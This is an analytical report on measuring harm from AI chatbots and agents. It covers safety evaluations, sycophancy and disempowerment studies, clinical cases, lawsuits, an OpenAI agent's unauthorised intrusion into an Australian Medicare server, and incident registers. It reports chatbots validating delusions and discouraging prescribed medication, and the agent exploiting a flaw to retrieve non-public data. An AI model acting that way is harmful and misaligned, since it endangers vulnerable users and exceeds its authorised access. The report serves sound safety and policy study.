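OpenAI also reported how often two versions of its GPT-5 model followed the guidelines on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Subject | August version, replies that complied | October version, replies that complied | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
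| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the 91% does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. Suppose conversations this hard make up 1% of all those about suicide, and the model fails in 9% of them and in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.19%, nearly 50 times lower than the 9% in the test. These proportions are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

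The improvement may not carry over to live use either. For severe symptoms, failures fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in live use. Selection could explain part of the gap, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the model's safety report. As with the Whisper recordings chosen because they had produced failures, even a model that was no better overall would be likely to show some improvement.

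Hard tests are still useful for comparing models, because a random sample of live conversations contains few failures. OpenAI has since used the same approach for speech. Its voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 98% on synthetic prompts about self-harm and 84% on those about mental health, while the older voice mode scored 72% and 57%. OpenAI again warns that the scores do not indicate safety across all live traffic.

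### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined how Claude responds to people as well as the state they are in. They classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. This has three forms:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
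- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is abusive, and may end up with values that are not their own.
- Action distortion potential means that the user lets Claude make personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude has written word for word.

Anthropic found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Vulnerability is not a failure by Claude, but moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users.

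The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate understates the risk to someone asking whether to leave a spouse.

Classification errors could change these numbers substantially. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the 110,233 that remained. In a separate check, the first stage wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which makes the published rates slightly too low. False positives could raise them by much more. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations, or 1% of those the larger model rated. If that model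 wrongly rated 1% of conversations as severe, those errors alone would account for the whole figure.

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable for such a subjective task, but 50 conversations are too few to tell whether the false-positive rate is 1% or 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates. Their published confidence intervals cover only sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations.

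### Potential and actual harm

A conversation can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be glad they sent it, may rewrite it, or may never send it. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to a doctor, who has great power over what a patient believes and does but normally uses it in the patient's interest.

They therefore also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Those rates amount to roughly 1 in 10 of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential and 1 in 50 of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. They found no cases of actual value judgment distortion.

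Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following Claude's advice will never come back to say so. That is plausible, but false positives could outnumber the missed cases. The researchers tuned these classifiers on only a handful of real examples. They argue that an error-prone classifier would have produced many more detections, but wrongly flagging 1 in 50 of the conversations with action distortion potential would account for every detected case of actual action distortion.

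### Why user ratings are a poor signal of harm

Users can give each Claude reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that looked for harm only among complaints, instead of using classifiers, would miss many of these conversations.

This is not very surprising, since people like hearing that they are right. Among users who seemed to have acted, approval fell below average when they had apparently gone against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Someone who believes that Claude has exposed a plot against them has no reason to complain, so ratings are least useful for detecting harm that the user cannot see.

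The comparison does not show that people prefer to be misled. The people who rate conversations are not typical users, a rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Ratings can also affect future models, because developers train on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude. Users seemed to prefer such answers, but picking the replies that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much.

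### A rise with no settled cause

Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly.

A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or the people who give ratings may have changed. Better models could also have caused the rise by making fewer simple errors. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are rated because of simple errors and 20 are disempowering. If a new model cuts the 500 to 100 and nothing else changes, users rate only 600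 conversations, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so it would be wrong to cite the trend as evidence that Claude became more dangerous.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives newer figures, from March and April 2026, for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), a more common and usually milder failure. A classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. About 6% of users in the sample were asking for guidance, so sycophantic guidance conversations made up about 0.5% of the total. About a third of them concerned relationships, because people asked about that topic so often. In tests that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic,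 Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships. These conversations were also chosen for failure, so the halving may not apply to ordinary use.

### Access for outside researchers

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies whose products they describe. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who argues that companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. As a counterexample, Anthropic reported a rising trend that it could not explain, but outsiders still cannot check the number.

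In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. They may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. The studies looked at how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, not at rare severe harm.

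The system would not suit such a study well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the system drops any group with too few users or conversations, to protect privacy, and that Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and could be missing from the results. The system's descriptions also tend to overstate problems. For example, they may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. Nobody outside the company can read the conversations to check the descriptions or the classifiers' results.

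Independent collections avoid this dependence but are much smaller. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share. If severe reality distortion potential were as common there as on Claude, the collection would contain about 19 cases. If a harm did not appear in the collection, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of about 1 in 8,000 conversations. Applying that bound to wider use assumes that these users are typical, and people who agree to share their conversations may well not be.

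### What a comparison group would add

Even perfect classifiers and full access would not show whether chatbots make people worse. The 0.15% of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning might include people the chatbot harmed, people who turned to it because they were already suicidal, and people it helped, and the figure would be the same whatever the proportions. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead.

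To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what happens to similar people who do not use the chatbot, or who use it differently. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot. Random assignment deals with this problem. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined an analysis of ChatGPT use with a randomised trial in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

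Trials work well for common outcomes such as loneliness, but rare outcomes require far more participants. Suppose 0.15% of people would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week without a chatbot, and using one raises this to 0.18%. A trial would need about 290,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among a billion users, the same increase would mean 300,000 more people showing signs of suicidal planning each week.

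A developer has enough users to run an experiment this large on two versions of a model, for instance by releasing an update to a random half of them first. That would show which version is safer, but not whether either is safer than having no chatbot. The developer would also need information from outside the chat, such as follow-up surveys or medical records, because the transcript does not show whether a distressed user who stopped writing recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

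## How a rare failure becomes an injury

A wrong dose shown on a screen injures a child only if a parent believes it and measures it out, nobody catches the mistake in time, and the damage is hard to undo. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses "chain of harm" to mean the events between a system's deployment and the injury, and counts an injury as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and notes that a system's errors can coincide with failures by the people supervising it.

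### From output to injury

At a million answers a day and one tenfold overdose per million, the dosing chatbot gives 365 dangerous answers a year. Suppose 40% of parents act on the answer without reading the label, which leaves 146. The syringe in the box holds only a normal dose, and nine in ten of these parents stop when they find they would have to fill it ten times. About 15 children get the overdose. Doctors have an effective antidote, but it works best early, and if it comes too late for one child in 20, the chatbot causes 0.73 lasting injuries a year, or about three every four years. In general,

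injuries = dangerous outputs × share acted on × share not caught × share not reversed.

Each share has to be measured among the cases that got through the earlier steps. The parents who gave the overdose trusted the chatbot more than the label and the syringe, so when the child starts vomiting, many will ask the chatbot about that too. If it replies that vomiting is normal with a fever, and half of the children therefore reach hospital too late instead of one in 20, the total rises to 7.3 a year, even though the dosing answers are no worse than before.

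Different people can interrupt the chain at each step, depending on how the system is used.

| Step | One false answer | Long conversation | Agent acting on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output produced | Model asks what the question is for, or shows a fixed dosing table | Model keeps disagreeing with a delusion after hundreds of messages | Developer trains the agent to stop when a site refuses access |
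| Believed or executed | User checks the label | User takes a break, or talks to a person | Developer cuts off the internet, or requires approval for each action |
| Not caught | Pharmacist or relative notices | Family or doctor asks about chatbot use | Developer or target detects the intrusion |
| Hard to reverse | Early treatment | Crisis care | Prompt warning, so that the target can close the gap |

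### A false answer acted on

In August 2025, three doctors in Seattle published the case of a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride), he had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. Shah and Morrin (2026), citing the case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, write that a chatbot "reportedly" suggested the bromide.

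Blood tests established that the man had bromide poisoning, but the link to ChatGPT comes from him, and the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so ChatGPT may have given him an answer that was reasonable for cleaning when he meant to ask about his diet. A doctor would probably have asked why he wanted to know, and so caught the mistake before he ate any bromide. Instead, he ate it for three months without anyone noticing. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

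In its terms of use, OpenAI tells customers not to treat its models' answers as a substitute for professional advice. This warning may matter in court, but it does little to protect someone who is already following the advice.

In a pending California lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The claim is unproven. To link the schedule to her death, the parents would have to show that she followed it and that coming off the medicine killed her. A gradual taper is harder to recognise as dangerous than a tenfold dose, because it looks like what a careful doctor would write.

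### Conversations that deepen a crisis

In a mental health crisis, harm may build up over hundreds of replies, few of which would look alarming alone. The best-known court case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. Neither side disputes that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in.

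OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 court response, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A chatbot can point a teenager to a helpline 100 times and still, in one reply, persuade the teenager not to talk to a parent. Its average reply would still be good. Around the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. Most of the tests described earlier ask a model single questions, so they would miss that weakness.

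More lawsuits followed in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. He is apparently also the plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions. Because he survived, he can testify about how the replies affected him, whereas a bereaved family has to infer this largely from the transcript.

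Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. At the start of December, seven weeks later, their claims were still allegations. The number of suits can grow even if the harm does not, because a publicised case prompts other families to look for a lawyer.

### What doctors have reported

Clinical case reports have a different weakness from lawsuits. Doctors choose cases because they are striking, though they are not trying to win damages. Shah and Morrin's report is unusually informative because the patient gave them a transcript. He was in his 30s, had no psychiatric history, and had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

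ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply included "you might be a prototype for what's next". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and that he was checking in and wanting care. He could easily take this to mean that asking the question proved he was well. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it.

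His partner and a friend had already taken him to the emergency department, which began to interrupt the events that were harming him. Doctors detained him under mental health law, he agreed to take the medicine, and his care plan banned him from using ChatGPT. He improved over the following weeks. By then he had also stopped taking drugs, was sleeping again and had been treated, so his recovery cannot show what difference the ban made.

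Shah and Morrin call any contribution by the chatbot to his illness "speculative" and consider the drugs a more likely cause. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger, since the transcript contains its advice against olanzapine and he gave that advice as a reason for refusing the medicine. He might have refused it anyway, as some manic patients do. He may also have asked ChatGPT to be supportive in another conversation that the doctors did not see.

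Other reports do not establish whether chatbot use caused the patient's symptoms. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His symptoms may have driven him to the chatbot, which may then have made them worse. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages started three months before she came to hospital, but she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

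Researchers have proposed an explanation that fits these cases. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a common path in which someone starts with practical questions and moves on to personal ones. Flattering replies then strengthen a false belief, which leads the person to ask more such questions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add the user's existing vulnerabilities and the model's tendency to invent facts. They are right to call the mechanism provisional, because much of the evidence comes from media reports. A journalist is more likely to write about someone who followed this path than about someone who asked a chatbot about a delusion and then went to a doctor.

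Counting published cases does not measure how common the problem is. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as Case 21 and a review of other research as Case 22, so reading the case numbers as a count of patients would give too high a total.

Even a complete count of patients would need to be compared with the number expected without chatbots. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use chatbots. A billion adult users would include 250,000 new cases a year, and many of those people would have had strange conversations with a chatbot shortly before they fell ill. Doctors could publish thousands of such cases even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 2,500 extra cases a year, which nobody could distinguish from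 the other 250,000 by reading case reports. Doctors can learn from a good case report that chatbots can injure someone in a particular way, and what to ask patients about, but not how often such injuries happen or what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

### Controlled studies of harm and benefit

The randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation, such as personal or non-personal. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. Everyone had access to ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

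A trial published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The researchers gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder access to Therabot for four weeks, and put another 104 on a waiting list as a comparison group. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 without it. That is a substantial benefit, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make a treatment look better than it would against another form of support.

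Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The result therefore applies to a purpose-built chatbot monitored by staff, a check that a general chatbot used alone at night lacks. A sample of 106 users is also too small to reveal much about rare harm. Even if none had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%.

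### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

An agent can cause an injury without anyone believing a false answer, because it can act on its own. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models, and it was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

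The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). No patient is known to have been hurt. The first three steps happened, and the severity stayed low only because of the kind of data the flaw exposed. If the server had held patient records, nobody could have made any copied ones private again.

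The warning was slow to arrive.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office being informed | 9 |
| From then to the public announcement on 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 97 days. It found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, which helps to explain why finding it took so long. That does not explain why the government then went 29 days without a warning about the flaw, which somebody with worse intentions could also have found.

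The government also lost time, because OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it about 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves.

OpenAI does not dispute that the access was unauthorised, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or login details, but this is harder to verify because the evidence includes the company's own records of what the agent did. Ministers were not confident that they understood the agent's actions until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The purpose of the research was also unclear at first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese assumed it was commercial, whereas OpenAI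 explained that the breach had happened while it was evaluating a model.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, monitor models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). These measures mostly help at the third and fourth steps. OpenAI could have stopped this breach at the second step by keeping an agent without normal safeguards off the open internet.

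*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Because PM&C conducted the review, the government was partly reviewing itself. In September, Albanese said the government would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In November, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

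### Benefits to many and injuries to a few

Kwon began his testimony at the Sydney hearing with an apology. Later, Andrew Hastie, an opposition politician, gave him 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs, climate change and the "great benefits" AI could bring to ordinary people.

The argument behind that pitch is serious, particularly for chatbots and mental health. Suppose a million people in crisis talk to a chatbot, and it saves the lives of 1,000 who would otherwise have died but leads to the deaths of 100 who would otherwise have lived. Withdrawing it would lead to 900 more deaths overall. But the 100 deaths would appear in lawsuits and newspapers, while most of the 1,000 survivors would never know they were at risk. A regulator who responded only to visible injuries would make the wrong decision. Nobody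 knows the real numbers, and the deaths may outnumber the lives saved, but the argument is right that both should be counted.

It also compares the chatbot with no chatbot, which is often the wrong comparison for a developer. If a better safeguard would prevent 80 of the 100 deaths and still save all 1,000 survivors, the benefit to the survivors doesn't justify leaving it out. The decision is harder when a safeguard also drives some people away. A chatbot that ends every conversation at the first mention of suicide would avoid some terrible replies, but it would also cut off people who had nobody else to talk to at that hour. If this prevented 80 deaths but lost 200 of the lives that the chatbot would have saved, it would do more harm than good.

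Even when an AI system's benefits clearly outweigh its harms, the benefits and harms fall on different people. Adam Raine's parents gain nothing from a stranger's recovery. Vaccines raise the same problem, and the United States has run a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries since 1988. Families can claim without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and most vaccines stay on the market. People can think an injured child should get help without believing that the vaccine does more harm than good.

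A similar scheme for chatbots would be difficult to run, because someone would have to decide which deaths the chatbot caused, and case reports and transcripts often don't contain enough evidence to tell. A scheme that paid too readily might lead companies to stop their chatbots from discussing illness or suicide at all, while one that demanded strict proof would pay almost nobody. These problems are reasons to design compensation carefully, but they do not reduce what is owed to the injured person. Whether a product should stay available depends on its effects on everyone, while a claim for compensation depends on what happened to one person and whether the company could reasonably have prevented it.

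## How incidents are recorded and reported

If a chatbot gives a wrong dose that injures a child, the family and the hospital will know, but the case probably won't appear in public registers of AI incidents unless a journalist writes about it. Researchers and officials mostly use three registers: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

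### How an event gets into a register

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published source. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event and some harm or near harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the source to it as another report, and does the same with any later lawsuit about the event. For a new event, the editor writes a neutral description of about 500 characters and tags the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever it harmed. The entry records a public allegation, and the editors do not investigate whether it is true.

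The AIAAIC also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It codes each entry by features such as country, sector and technology.

The OECD uses software to identify incidents in news coverage. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events and passes on those that mention AI. Language models sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If the articles receive different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes the description and looks for similar events already in the monitor.

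| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | A sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm |
| Near misses | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm | No separate rule in the definition | Classed as hazards, with other events that could plausibly lead to harm |
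| Who selects the cases | Submitters and editors | Submitters and reviewers | Language models |

These differences affect what each register contains. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites AIAAIC entries about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and about journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Whether these count as incidents depends on the definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 incidents from the other two registers and left out the OECD monitor, because software selects its entries and its definition is broader. The paper also notes that a definition based on single events will miss harm that builds up gradually, such as a loss of critical thinking.

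The AIID has the most detailed rule on near misses. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is normally an "issue", a category for risks that have not yet led to an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such submissions had built up because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

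In the dosing example, about 131 parents a year stop only when they find they would have to fill the syringe ten times. The AIID could accept all of these cases as near harms, but it would probably receive none, because newspapers don't report that a parent decided not to give a dose.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a register depends on three things:

entries = exposure × injuries per use × share of injuries that reach the register.

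An incident register can gain more entries each year even as a system becomes safer per use. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million dosing questions in its first year and injures one child per million answers. If 5% of those 100 injuries reach the register, it gains 5 entries. The next year, the chatbot answers 300 million questions and injures half as many children per answer, which makes 150 injuries. Because the first cases have made journalists curious, 20% of the injuries now reach the register, and it gains 30 entries, six times as many as the year before.

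The registers rarely have a figure for exposure, and the share of injuries that reach them is unknown. Coverage also depends on a small number of people. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. The United States accounted for 47% of the incidents in the AIAAIC. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that almost all the AIID's sources are in English. They suspect that its many entries about police technology, including seven about the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, partly reflect the interests of a few editors.

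Severity is also hard to judge from news reports. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. For instance, they assumed that a man had been wrong to have his dog put down after a chatbot persuaded him to do it. This is reasonable for classifying possible harms, but it would inflate a count of actual harms.

### Robotaxi crashes in two records

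Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based record against a legally required one. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to file their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these filings with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars. They treated the entries the way epidemiologists treat disease reports, which are late, incomplete and more common when the public is worried.

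From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while companies filed up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Shifting the news record by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records agreed on the phase in 15% of months, when chance alone would give about 10%. (They put the overlap at 85 months, but the dates they give span 74.)

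The AIID and California's filings disagree partly because they differ in scope. The AIID includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas on driver assistance, neither of which appears in California's filings. The two would therefore have disagreed somewhat even if the news had covered every crash.

In October 2023, one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company suspended operations. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to near zero, while other companies kept filing theirs. But the AI Incident Database's monthly count for all autonomous vehicles was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage.

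That explanation is plausible, but the rise is tiny. The standard deviation of the monthly counts is about 0.87 incidents, so a rise of 0.37 standard deviations is about two extra incidents in half a year, which could easily be chance. The fall in Cruise's filings is much less likely to be chance, but it does not show that the cars had become safer, because they had stopped driving.

Abraham and colleagues tested the suspension along with 16 other events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and commercial launches. After correcting for 17 comparisons, they found no statistically significant change in the AIID's record following any of the events. Only six of the 17 changes went in the expected direction. They suggest that companies react so fast to a fatal crash that the rise and the fall cancel out.

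More likely, the test could have detected only a large change. With six months of data on each side, a change has to exceed about 1.3 standard deviations to be significant, even before the correction. That is nearly seven extra incidents in half a year, when the usual number is about four, so a fatal crash could double the number of recorded incidents without producing a significant result.

Dividing incidents by miles driven allows a better comparison over time. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, a period with 39 AIID incidents, or about 1.7 per million miles. Some of those incidents happened outside California. The rate fell over the period, but the trend was not significant. Abraham and colleagues think the figures suggest that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The data are compatible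 with that, but also with no change in risk or a modest increase.

They conclude that statistical models alone cannot estimate the risk from news reports, and propose that panels of experts interpret the reports instead. To demonstrate this, they used AI Incident Database entries to identify the main changes in California's robotaxi traffic, including Cruise's arrival and departure, but they already knew the history. A fairer test would ask experts to judge an industry whose official crash figures they had not seen.

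### Totals and trends

The AIID held 657 incidents in May 2024, 962 in March 2025 and 1,200 in October 2025. It grew by about 30 incidents a month in the first period and 34 in the second, although some additions were older events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset from all three registers, with 1,478 entries from the AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. The OECD's higher total reflects automated collection and a broader definition more than differences in how much harm each register covers.

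Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Malicious uses, such as scams, grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The use of AI also grew enormously over these years, so the rate of harm per use may have fallen even though recorded incidents rose.

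The OECD also changed the method behind its series in November 2024. It has been relabelling older entries with the new method, but a jump around that date in an older copy of the data may reflect the change in method rather than a change in AI. The new method adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a long trial could appear as several incidents. The OECD's description also gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

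One way to account for the growth in coverage is to measure each theme's share of it. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does this for 14 themes in the OECD's data, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The shares show where attention is moving, but a theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises.

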